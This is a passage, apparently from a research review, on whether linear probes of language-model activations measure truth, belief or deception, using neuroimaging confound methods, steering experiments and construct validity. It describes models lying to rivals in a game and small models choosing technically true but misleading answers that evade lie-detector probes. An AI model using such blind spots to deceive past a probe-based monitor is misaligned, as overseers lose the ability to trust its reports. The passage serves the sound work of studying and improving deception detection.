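| Training cases where C disagrees with T | Test: C agrees | Test: C independent | Test: C reversed |
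|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 51% | 3% |
| 10% | 97% | 53% | 10% |
| 25% | 91% | 62% | 33% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Researchers can sometimes tell which row applies before training a probe. Jayabahu gives a formula for probes that learn from equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions. If the model lies in a share h of its replies after honest instructions and a share d after deceptive ones, the instruction matches what the model does in ½[(1 − h) + d] of cases. For example, a model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 85% of the time when told to deceive follows the instruction in 90% of cases, as in the second row.

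If T and C agree in every case, no statistical correction can separate them, and the researcher needs new data.

Balancing also removes only the confounds the researcher balances. Jayabahu took a probe trained on both allies and rivals in the game where the prompt states the flag, and tested it on the version where the model has to work the flag out. Its AUROC fell to 0.282 for one model. Probes trained on that version reached 1.000. The first probe's direction must have depended on something else about the simpler game.

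### Why balancing across people can fail

Experimenters often balance a confound across participants instead of within each one. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) showed in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* that this does not protect a typical decoding study from the confound.

Suppose people apply two rules, A and B, and a brain region responds more strongly whenever someone takes longer to answer. Half of the participants are slower with rule A and half with rule B. The slower rule raises the signal by 1 unit, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

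| | Slower with A | Slower with B | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal for A minus signal for B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Decoding accuracy | 69% | 69% | 69% |

A conventional analysis averages the differences in signal between the rules across people, so the effect of reaction time cancels. A decoding study usually trains a separate classifier for each person and averages the accuracies. A classifier does equally well whichever rule produces the stronger signal, so the effect remains in the average. The group result then suggests that the region represents the rule when it only responds to difficulty.

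Todd and colleagues found this pattern in new fMRI data. Decoding appeared to reveal rule representations in prefrontal cortex where the conventional analysis found nothing, but this result disappeared when they controlled for reaction time. They criticised only claims that a region represents something. According to Discover's *fMRI More Voxels More Problems*, they did not object to the claim that activity in a region can predict behaviour.

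Woolgar, Golland and Bode accepted in their reply, *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* (2014), that decoding is more sensitive to confounds of this kind. But removing the effect of reaction time from their own data, in two different ways, made a negligible difference to rule decoding. A later study, *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks*, also kept its main findings after adding reaction time as a covariate. Reaction time is therefore not a general explanation for rule decoding. Todd and colleagues' argument about direction still holds, because it depends on how studies combine their results and not on the size of the reaction time effect.

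The obvious solution is to balance the confound within each person. Another is to train one decoder on some participants and test it on the others. This preserves the direction of an effect, but the decoder can't use fine patterns that differ between brains.

### Discarding cases

Researchers who discover a confound after collecting the data can still balance it by leaving cases out. Snoek and colleagues tested this by decoding gender from brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. The confound was brain size, which alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8 (chance was 0.5). They excluded participants until brain size and gender were no longer significantly correlated, which left 117 of the 217 for the analysis of grey matter.

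In many settings the decoder did better after balancing, even though it had less data and had lost a major source of information. Snoek and colleagues traced this to the cases they had dropped, which the decoder got wrong more often than the cases they had kept. In a simulated dataset that they picked because it showed the effect most clearly, balancing raised accuracy from 59% to 80%. The decoder was wrong on 75% of the dropped cases and 20% of the kept ones.

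Snoek and colleagues conclude that discarding cases inflates accuracy. But some of the increase could be real, because a confound can obscure a signal as well as produce a false one. If the confound C pushes a feature in the opposite direction from the target T, the cases where C and T agree are the hardest to classify, and balancing mostly removes those. Snoek and colleagues think this is unlikely for a confound so closely correlated with the target. Either way, the higher score comes from an unusual selection of people and would not hold for the population.

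Matching also narrows the range of the data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of decoding muscular strength while controlling for sex, where pairing men and women of equal strength would discard many of the strongest and weakest people. Researchers who train truth probes can mostly avoid this problem by writing more sentences for the combinations of truth value and confound that they lack.

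### Subtracting the confound

Confound regression keeps every case and changes the features instead. For each feature, the researcher fits a line that predicts the feature from the confound, then subtracts the prediction:

corrected feature = feature − slope × C

In ordinary regression, people often control for a confound by adding it to the model as another predictor. Snoek and colleagues explain that this fails in decoding because the result of interest is the accuracy of the whole model, which another informative predictor can only raise.

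Subtraction also removes part of the target. If C disagrees with T in 10% of cases in the two-feature example, their correlation is 0.8. Feature 2 has a slope of 2 on C, so subtracting 2C leaves only noise. C has no effect on feature 1, but the slope is still 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 because C predicts T, which does affect feature 1. Subtracting 0.4C leaves feature 1 an average of 0.1 on the correct side of zero when C and T agree, and 0.9 when they disagree. The decoder is then right in 54% of the cases where they agree and 82% of those where they disagree, or 57% overall, compared with 69% for the original feature 1. If C and T always agree, the slope for feature 1 is 0.5 and accuracy falls to 50%.

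The stage at which researchers subtract the confound also matters. Many studies subtracted it from the whole dataset before splitting the data for cross-validation. When Snoek and colleagues did this, several scores fell significantly below chance. In simulated data with 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound identical to the target, accuracy was 0%.

This happens because the correction gives the two classes exactly the same average over the whole dataset. If class A happens to average 0.1 above class B in the half used for training, it must average 0.1 below class B in the other half, so the classifier learns a difference that is reversed in the test data. With more features, the classifier has more of these reversed differences to learn.

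Snoek and colleagues therefore estimate the slopes from the training data alone and apply them to both the training and test data. This gave chance accuracy on the noise data. Accuracy for gender was lower than without correction but still above chance, which is good evidence that the scans contain information about gender beyond what brain size predicts linearly. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* reports a similar comparison for decoding sex from resting-state fMRI. Estimating the slopes within the training data gave accuracies closer to those on new data, but no correction worked consistently when the new dataset had a different distribution of the confound.

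The bias may also explain part of the dispute about reaction time. Snoek and colleagues point out that Todd and colleagues subtracted reaction time from the whole dataset, which could have removed real rule decoding. Woolgar and colleagues included reaction time when they estimated the activity patterns. The two teams also used different data, so reanalysing Todd and colleagues' data with the corrected procedure would be a better test.

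Even the corrected procedure removes only effects the fitted model can represent. If head motion makes a voxel noisier without changing its average, fitting a straight line won't remove this effect, and a decoder may still be able to use it.

### Running the same analysis on the confound or on noise

Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, recommend running the complete decoding analysis on other inputs. These can be design variables such as trial order, extra measurements such as reaction times, or random numbers. The analysis has to stay the same, because a simpler check can miss a problem that affects the decoder.

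Their first example has four runs with two trials each. The signal depends only on trial order and is 10 in the first trial and 20 in the second. The experimenter has balanced the order of conditions A and B across runs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A, B | A, B | B, A | B, A |
| Signal for A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Signal for B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a t-test, which compares the averages, finds no difference. A researcher then trains a classifier on runs 2 to 4 and tests it on run 1. In the training runs, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that the higher signal means A. In run 1 the higher signal is B, so both predictions are wrong. This happens whichever run the researcher leaves out, so accuracy is 0%. The full design is balanced, but leaving out one run unbalances the training data in the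 opposite direction from the test data.

If reaction times also depend on trial order, a t-test on them finds nothing either. Running the classifier on trial numbers or reaction times gives 0% accuracy, which reveals the problem. Testing on one run of each order at a time fixes the problem. Choosing the order at random for each run does not work as well, because accuracy averages 50% over many experiments but any single experiment gives 0%, 75% or 100%.

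A score far below chance can therefore come from how researchers divide or correct a single dataset. This does not explain the near-zero scores of truth probes in the reversed tests, because researchers trained those probes on separate datasets.

Görgen and colleagues' second example uses real scans from 17 people who pressed a button with the left or right index finger. The researchers averaged 12 left presses and 3 right presses in each run, then decoded left versus right from the averages. Decoding succeeded across large parts of the brain within two seconds of the press, before the blood response could have carried the information. When they ran the same analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers, 33% gave a significant result instead of the expected 5%.

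Random numbers contain no information about fingers, so the cause had to be in the analysis. An average of 3 trials has twice the standard deviation of an average of 12, and a linear classifier can exploit the difference. If both classes average zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, a boundary at 1 puts 84% of the narrow class below it and 31% of the wide class above it, for an accuracy of about 58%. Using equal numbers of presses reduced the false positives to 5.4%. The remaining information was in motor and sensory areas at a plausible delay.

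These checks can also show whether a correction has worked. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares several corrections by testing, for each one, whether the scans still predict sex and recruitment site and whether sex and site predict drinking.

The checks take little effort, and researchers can run many of them before collecting any data. Their main limitation is that they only catch confounds someone has thought of and recorded. A positive result also warns of a possible confound without showing that the decoder uses it. In the two-feature example, C alone predicts T perfectly in the original data, but it would do so even if feature 2 didn't exist and the decoder had no access to C. Garg's text-only classifiers in the previous section were a check of this kind.

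### Control tasks with random labels

In the late 2010s, researchers who probed language models worried instead about memorisation. They often trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, and a powerful probe could succeed by memorising the part of speech of each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that such a probe might learn that "walk" is a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. It can still succeed on held-out sentences, because they contain many of the same words.

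*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same probe on meaningless labels. Every distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it throughout, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising the assignments. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, which suggests that much of its success could come from memorising. If it scored 71% on the control task instead, its selectivity would be 26 points.

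Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which supports preferring linear probes. Selectivity also differed between a trained language model and a baseline with random representations when their accuracies were close.

Later work questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word one fixed label removes the ambiguity of natural language and makes the task fairly trivial. A probe that memorises every training word makes errors only on new words. If 10% of the test words are new and guessing the most common label for them is wrong 85% of the time, the probe still scores 91.5%. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially for all three methods tested. Memorising is therefore easier with some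 representations than others, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule.

None of these measures tests for a confound. In the two-feature example, a linear decoder has two weights and an offset, so it can't memorise random labels and scores 50% on them. The original, confounded decoder's selectivity is 98 − 50 = 48 points, and the repaired decoder's is 69 − 50 = 19. The confounded decoder scores higher because C is a real feature of the recorded data and predicts the labels without memorising. It would also have the shorter description length. A truth probe that detects compliance could pass a control task for the same reason.

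### Reading the decoder's weights

A large decoder weight does not show that a location carries the signal, which matters to a surgeon who has to decide where to remove brain tissue. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, discuss when weights can be validly interpreted.

Consider two channels that share a disturbance D, such as an eye blink, with a standard deviation of 1:

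channel 1 = T + D + noise

channel 2 = D + noise

Each channel has its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Channel 2 contains no information about T, but it measures the disturbance, so subtracting it from channel 1 makes T easier to read. Linear discriminant analysis gives weights proportional to (1.25, −1) and an accuracy of 93%, compared with 81% for channel 1 alone. A map of these weights would mark channel 2 as an important location.

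The usual correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, as *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* did before comparing the voxels that contributed to decoding each kind of rule. Here the variances are 2.25 and 1.25, and the covariance is 1:

channel 1: 2.25 × 1.25 − 1 × 1 = 1.81

channel 2: 1 × 1.25 − 1.25 × 1 = 0

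The corrected values correctly show that only channel 1 varies with T. A difference-in-means probe gives channel 2 no weight even without correction, because the channel's average is the same for both classes. But the probe can't cancel the disturbance, so its accuracy stays at 81%. So when a logistic-regression probe and a difference-in-means probe point in different directions, they may be detecting the same signal but handling the noise differently.

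The correction does not expose a confound. In the original two-feature example, the weights are (0.5, 2), and multiplying them by the covariance matrix gives (2.6, 10.5), which has the same 1 to 4 ratio. Both features differ between the classes in those data. A researcher who already knew that feature 2 encoded C would see the problem, but individual voxels and activations rarely have such clear meanings.

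## Does the brain or the model use the information that is decoded?

When a decoder passes every control in the previous section, its success shows that an experimenter can extract a variable from the recorded activity, but not that the brain or the model uses that activity to produce a response. For example, a scanner can measure signals from veins that neurons cannot use.

### Signals and receivers

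De-Wit and colleagues describe the problem using Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a transmitter sends a signal over a channel to a receiver. Their example is a thermostat, where the temperature gauge is the transmitter, a wire is the channel and the heater is the receiver. In one design, the heater runs for as long as current flows. In another, each pulse switches the heater on if it was off, and off if it was on. Someone who measured only the wire could not work out what the current does, because that depends on the heater.

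One argument is that most brain imaging treats the experimenter as the receiver of the information, although the question for neuroscience is what other parts of the cortex can receive. Orientation decoders compute a weighted sum of voxels from all of V1. The next area, V2, samples V1 in small patches, so a neuron there probably couldn't compute the same sum. Later areas might be able to, but successful decoding doesn't show that they do.

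Brain damage can impair a patient's use of information that an experimenter could still decode. The patient DF, for example, has maps of the visual field in V1 from which an experimenter could work out where objects are relative to each other, yet she is severely impaired at judging this herself. Her case shows that having a decodable map is not enough to make this judgement. It leaves open whether healthy brains use the map, since her damage may have affected areas that would normally use it.

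Sometimes the experimenter is the right receiver. De-Wit and colleagues give the examples of checking whether a coma patient is conscious and detecting lies.

### Linear classifiers as stand-ins for neurons

Inferring representation from decoding is more reasonable than it may seem. As Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument, a neuron can respond to a weighted sum of its inputs, and a linear classifier also computes one. If a linear classifier can extract a variable, then neurons that receive the same activity should be able to extract it too. Kamitani and Tong therefore warned against more flexible classifiers, which might find patterns that no neuron could.

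Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, meaning that they use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, most neurons in the motion area V5/MT+ respond selectively to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 do. But one fMRI study cited by Ritchie and colleagues decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Ranking the areas by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly suggest that V1 is the one that specialises in motion.

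### Do decodable patterns predict mistakes?

If the brain uses a pattern to perform a task, the pattern should differ when the person makes a mistake. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher tested this in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance* (2007). People judged which of three categories a shape belonged to while the researchers recorded from retinotopic cortex, which contains maps of the visual field, and from the lateral occipital complex (LOC), which responds to object shapes.

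The category could be decoded from both regions, but from the LOC only on trials that the person got right. In retinotopic cortex, the pattern was no weaker on errors. According to de-Wit and colleagues, the LOC decoder also tended to make the same mistakes as the participants. Williams and colleagues concluded that only some decodable patterns contribute to the response.

An example shows the limits of this test. Suppose there are two categories, and area A registers the right one on 95% of trials. Area B copies A but switches to the other category on a random 20% of trials, and the person's response always follows B. Area C copies B exactly but sends no output anywhere. The person is correct on 77% of trials.

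| Area | Does the response depend on it? | Decoding on correct trials | Decoding on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 99% | 83% |
| B | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| C | No | 100% | 0% |

Area A carries the right category on most errors, even though everything the person does depends on it. Area C predicts every mistake but has no influence on what the person does. The LOC result is therefore evidence that the LOC's patterns are closely related to the decision, but not that they cause it. The retinotopic cortex result is even weaker evidence that the brain ignores the patterns there, because the mistakes may arise at a later stage.

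The part of the LOC linked to behaviour also seems to depend on the task. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* found that activity patterns in the front of the region, but not the back, matched how similar the shapes looked to people. Williams and colleagues had found their link to behaviour in the back. The paper suggests the results differed because Williams and colleagues used very distinct categories, while its own shapes differed only subtly.

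Ritchie and colleagues want decoding studies to use a psychological model to predict behaviour in more detail. In signal detection theory, a person decides faster when the evidence is further from the boundary between two categories. Some studies have found that people respond faster when their brain activity is further from a classifier's boundary. This is better evidence that the brain uses the information than the classifier's accuracy alone, because it connects the layout of the activity to the decision. Ritchie and colleagues don't consider it sufficient, though. An unusually clear picture could produce both a fast response and a distinct pattern in an area that the decision doesn't use.

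More direct evidence comes from changing the activity. De-Wit and colleagues describe a study by van Kerkoerle and colleagues, who recorded from V1 and a later visual area, V4. High-frequency activity carried signals from V1 to V4, and low-frequency activity carried signals in the other direction. Inducing high-frequency activity in V1 increased activity in V4. This identifies a channel that V4 responds to, but not the variables that the channel carries.

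### The uncle's forecasts

Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar point about language models with an imaginary uncle who is always wrong about whether a share will rise or fall. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing everything he says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the uncle believes the opposite and invests accordingly.

A truth probe could report the facts rather than what the model treats as true. Training rewards the probe for matching the labels, so it will reverse or recombine the activations in whatever way best predicts those labels. Suppose a model treats Sydney as the capital of Australia. A probe trained on the facts is penalised for reporting this, even if the model's error explains its answers.

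To exclude such cases, Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern can be wrong about the property.

The nephew's forecasts meet the information condition but not the use condition. Ordinary probing tests only for information. The misrepresentation condition is more controversial. Harding includes it because a representation should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that it isn't needed to decide whether something is a representation, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for identifying beliefs. Both papers keep some form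 of the use condition.

An experiment could detect the uncle's case. If someone persuades the uncle that a share will rise, he buys it, but the nephew's forecast changes to say it will fall. The uncle's behaviour therefore changes in the opposite direction to the one the forecast implies. A test of use has to predict which way behaviour will change, not just that it will change.

### Shifting a statement from false to true

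Researchers can run this kind of experiment on a language model by adding a vector to its activations and letting the computation continue. Marks and Tegmark did so in 2023 with two LLaMA-2 models. Their prompt gave two labelled examples, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'. This statement is: TRUE", and then a new statement for the model to label.

They first found where to intervene by copying activations from a prompt with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada into one with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Copying the activations at the end of the statement made the answer "TRUE" more likely, so the model's answer depends on something stored there. They then added the truth directions from their probes to the activations at those positions. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements in the training data would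 give the same probe output as the average activation for true ones.

To measure the effect, they took the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" and calculated

effect = (shifted false − original false) / (original true − original false)

For example, if this difference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the shift raises the average for false ones to 0.45, the effect is 0.85/1 = 0.85. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. They used the same method to calculate the effect of subtracting the direction from true statements. The table gives the results for statements about Spanish translations.

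| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities with negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities with negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
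| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions came from sentences about cities but changed the model's judgements about Spanish words. This is good evidence that the model uses something the two topics share, and much better evidence than classification alone.

In the 13B model, logistic regression had far less effect than the difference in means, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on these statements. The two-channel example from the previous section suggests why. Only channel 1 carries the target T, but logistic regression also gives channel 2 a negative weight to cancel a shared disturbance. To change T from −1 to +1, the activations should move by (2, 0), which is the difference in means. Moving along the logistic-regression weights until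 that probe's score changes by the same amount gives a shift of (1.22, −0.98). If the model's answer depends only on channel 1, this shift has 61% of the intended effect, and the movement in channel 2 has none. A weak effect can therefore mean that the probe's direction is poorly suited to intervening, even if the model uses the variable.

The result in the last row of the table is harder to reconcile with a truth direction. The direction came from the passages with likely and unlikely endings, not from factual statements, yet it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this worked because truth and likelihood are closely correlated for Spanish translations. But this correlation also makes the translations a poor test of whether the other directions changed the model's representation of truth or of likelihood. The truth directions had larger effects, but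 this could partly reflect larger shifts, because the researchers scaled each direction to its own training data. Negated translations would be a better test, because truth and likelihood are negatively correlated in them.

### Steering a model's answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used truth directions to change what a model writes. They used answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA to train a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The best probe on LLaMA-7B was 83.3% accurate. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their main setting, and shifted each head's output towards "truthful" every time the model generated a token.

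Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise score well by always answering "I have no comment". For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. They also compared several directions in LLaMA-7B, choosing the best strength for each.

| Direction | Truthful × informative |
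|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% |
| Logistic regression | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which direction was used. Alpaca did not improve by evading questions, since the published figures imply that about 98% of its steered answers were informative. For Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

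The direction may still have changed the style of the answers more than their accuracy. When Alpaca ranked answers that the researchers supplied, steering raised accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.9%. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so a tendency to contradict popular claims would improve the score. But the same directions also raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on three other datasets, by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. That tendency is less likely to explain these gains, though they are small.

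Li and colleagues also report that the probes were 40 percentage points more accurate than LLaMA-7B's own answers, and suggest that the model often has the right answer internally but gives a wrong one. The gap overstates how often this happens, because the probe judges whether a given answer is true and would be right about half the time by guessing, while the model has to produce an answer from scratch.

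### Moving a premise

If a model uses truth in its reasoning, a change in how it represents the truth of one statement should also change how it represents the truth of a related statement. Schouten and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-13B using science questions. For example, one prompt contains the question of whether New York's shortest day is in December or June, an assertion that "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is correct, and a proposed answer, called the hypothesis.

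They shifted the activations for the premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, and used the same direction to read the probability of the hypothesis. This probability fell for hypotheses that the premise supports and rose for those it contradicts. The largest change was about ten percentage points, and the direction from logistic regression again had a smaller effect than the difference in means.

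The changes for supported and contradicted hypotheses went in opposite directions, so the model must have combined the shifted premise with its relation to the hypothesis. If the model had only copied the shift to later tokens, or if the shift had disrupted its processing, both changes should have gone in the same direction.

It is less clear that the shift changed the truth of the premise, because it was applied to the word "correct" and could instead have changed what the prompt seemed to assert. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, when they trained the probes without premises, adding an irrelevant or scrambled premise often changed the output about as much as adding the real one. So the directions don't cleanly measure what follows from the premise.

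### Decoding accuracy and causal effect in 2026

More recent studies confirm that some decoded directions affect a model's output, but a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) learned a direction for correct answers from 200 questions and used it to steer Qwen2-7B on 617 others. The strongest shifts forward and backward along this direction gave results 9.1 percentage points apart. The difference was less than one point for random directions and for directions at right angles to the learned one.

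Steering in a control direction can sometimes change a model's answers too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final yes-or-no answer before the model had written any reasoning. Steering against the predicted answer reversed it more often than steering in an orthogonal direction did. But strong orthogonal steering often reversed about half the answers, as we would expect if it made the model answer at random. A 50% reversal rate would therefore be no evidence that a probe had found the right direction.

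*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared decoding and steering directly. Its probes predicted whether a model would acknowledge a hint placed in the question. On one set of questions, the effect of steering was not related to the probe's AUROC in any of the models, though the set had only four kinds of hint, too few to rule out a relationship. On another set, steering had almost no effect on Qwen-3.5 9B, even though the AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.98.

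Jayabahu found an even sharper contrast in the game where models lie to rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals decoded the flag perfectly, but small shifts along its direction had no consistent effect on the answers. One model that always lied to rivals still gave no truthful answers in 1,000 conversations at each of four shift strengths. The largest shift was 8.6% of the typical length of the activation vector, whereas the strongest shifts in *The Confidence Manifold* were 25% of the average length.

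This shows that a small shift may not change behaviour even when decoding is perfect. To reverse the flag reliably, the model must still use its value somewhere, perhaps at an earlier layer or token than the one Jayabahu shifted.

### What a causal effect shows about truth

Even when an intervention works, the direction may mix truth with something else. Von Klinski and colleagues found that most of the earlier probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B ranked answers by compliance when compliance conflicted with truth. Suppose one activation encodes truth, another encodes compliance, and a probe finds the direction (0.6, 0.8). Shifting the activations by 5 units along this direction adds 3 to the truth feature and 4 to the compliance feature. The table shows how much the output changes depending on which feature the model uses.

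| Feature the output depends on | Shift along the probe's direction | Shift truth only | Shift compliance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +3 | +5 | 0 |
| Compliance | +4 | 0 | +5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shift along the probe's direction changes the output in both of the first two cases. This change shows that the model uses something in that direction, but not that it uses truth. A control shift in a random direction doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions will contain very little of either feature.

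To tell the truth and compliance features apart, researchers need a task in which they predict different behaviour. They could show a model a reply that is true but disobeys an instruction, then ask in separate trials whether the reply is true and whether it follows the instruction. Shifting the truth feature should change the answer to the first question but not the second, and shifting the compliance feature should do the reverse.

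Marks and Tegmark's prompt could be adapted similarly by swapping the labels in its examples, so that true statements are marked "FALSE". A shift towards truth should then make the model more likely to answer "FALSE", while a direction that only promotes the word "TRUE" would still make "TRUE" more likely.

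## What would establish that a probe measures truth or belief?

Even if a probe passes a reversed test and its direction can change a model's answers, we may still not know whether its score measures truth, belief or something close to them. Psychologists face the same problem with tests of anxiety or intelligence, because they have no perfect measure of either to compare a new test with. They use the term "construct validity" for how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named after.

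### Three accounts of validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they failed an exam. If the test only has to predict sweating, that correlation is all anyone needs. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone could reply that it measures academic ambition. In their example, the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with how much electric shocks disrupt thinking (0.55) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A test of ambition should correlate with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

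This reasoning needs a theory of what goes with anxiety and what doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a system of laws connecting a construct to other constructs and to observations. The network gives the construct its meaning, so a sparse network leaves the meaning vague. As the network grows, a measure can become more trustworthy than the standard it started from. People first trusted thermometers because they agreed with the sense of touch, but mercury gave more regular results, for example for melting points, and people stopped using touch as the standard. A truth probe could likewise prove more reliable than its training labels, but only if its scores fit a wider range of results than the labels do.

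In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two properties by at least two methods. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same property. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different properties, even when they use the same method. For a truth probe, the second property could be compliance with instructions, and the second method could be a direct question to the model. If the truth probe's scores correlated 0.8 with those of a compliance probe but only 0.3 with the model's own answers about truth, the truth probe would lack both convergent and discriminant evidence.

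Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, give a simpler definition, under which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, points out that some devices clearly meet both conditions. With others, the attribute exists but may not cause the readings, or it is unclear whether the attribute exists. Both doubts apply to a probe for belief.

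These accounts can disagree about the same probe. Suppose a probe detects whether most written sources agree with a sentence, and its output matches truth on every dataset tried so far. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the evidence would support calling it a truth probe until someone found a case where truth and source agreement differ. Borsboom and colleagues would say it was never a valid truth probe, however strong the correlations.

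The causal definition also implies that a probe is a better candidate for measuring what the model treats as true than for measuring truth, although the two usually agree. Facts affect the probe's score only through the text the model has received. If France moved its capital to Lyon tomorrow, "Paris is the capital of France" would become false, but a model that had finished training would produce the same activations for that sentence, and the probe would give the same score.

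Steering experiments don't fully test the causal definition. They show that activity along the probe's direction affects the model's answers, but Borsboom and colleagues' condition concerns an earlier step: it requires the belief to affect the activity that the probe reads.

### Truth, belief or deception?

Researchers have used probes to look for at least four constructs. The table shows how these differ for the same kinds of reply.

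| Reply | False? | Contradicts default belief? | Contradicts persona's belief? | Meant to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant lies to hide a mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant repeats an error it always makes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| A model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is round | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
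| An assistant misleads with a true statement | No | No | No | Yes |

A dataset that contains only plain lies and honest answers can't show which of the four a probe measures. Von Klinski and colleagues chose default belief as their target for safety reasons, because users receive the same false information whether or not the model is playing a character. That target is sensible for a monitor, but choosing it doesn't settle what the model believes while it plays the character.

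The last row describes a kind of deception that a perfect truth probe would miss. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives an example from an American court case. An examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it wrongly suggested that he had never had a personal account.

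Berger tested whether small language models could mislead in the same way. For each of 97 questions, a model chose between an honest answer, a lie and a misleading statement that wasn't false. For example, when the question was what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading option was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Given two examples and an instruction to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading statement 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B 67 times and Mistral 7B only 22 times. Random guessing would give about 32.

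Berger then trained truth probes on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, presented either alone or as replies to questions, and tested the probes on the three kinds of answer in the same format.

| Model | Training format | Lies flagged | Misleading statements flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentence alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reply to a question | 84% | 74% | 7% |
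| Gemma 2 9B | Sentence alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reply to a question | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Sentence alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Reply to a question | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Probes trained on single sentences flagged about half of the misleading statements and missed the rest. Berger calls the misses a blind spot, which is right if the probes are meant to detect deception. But the statements weren't false, so a probe for truth shouldn't have flagged any of them. The probes must also have responded to something other than truth.

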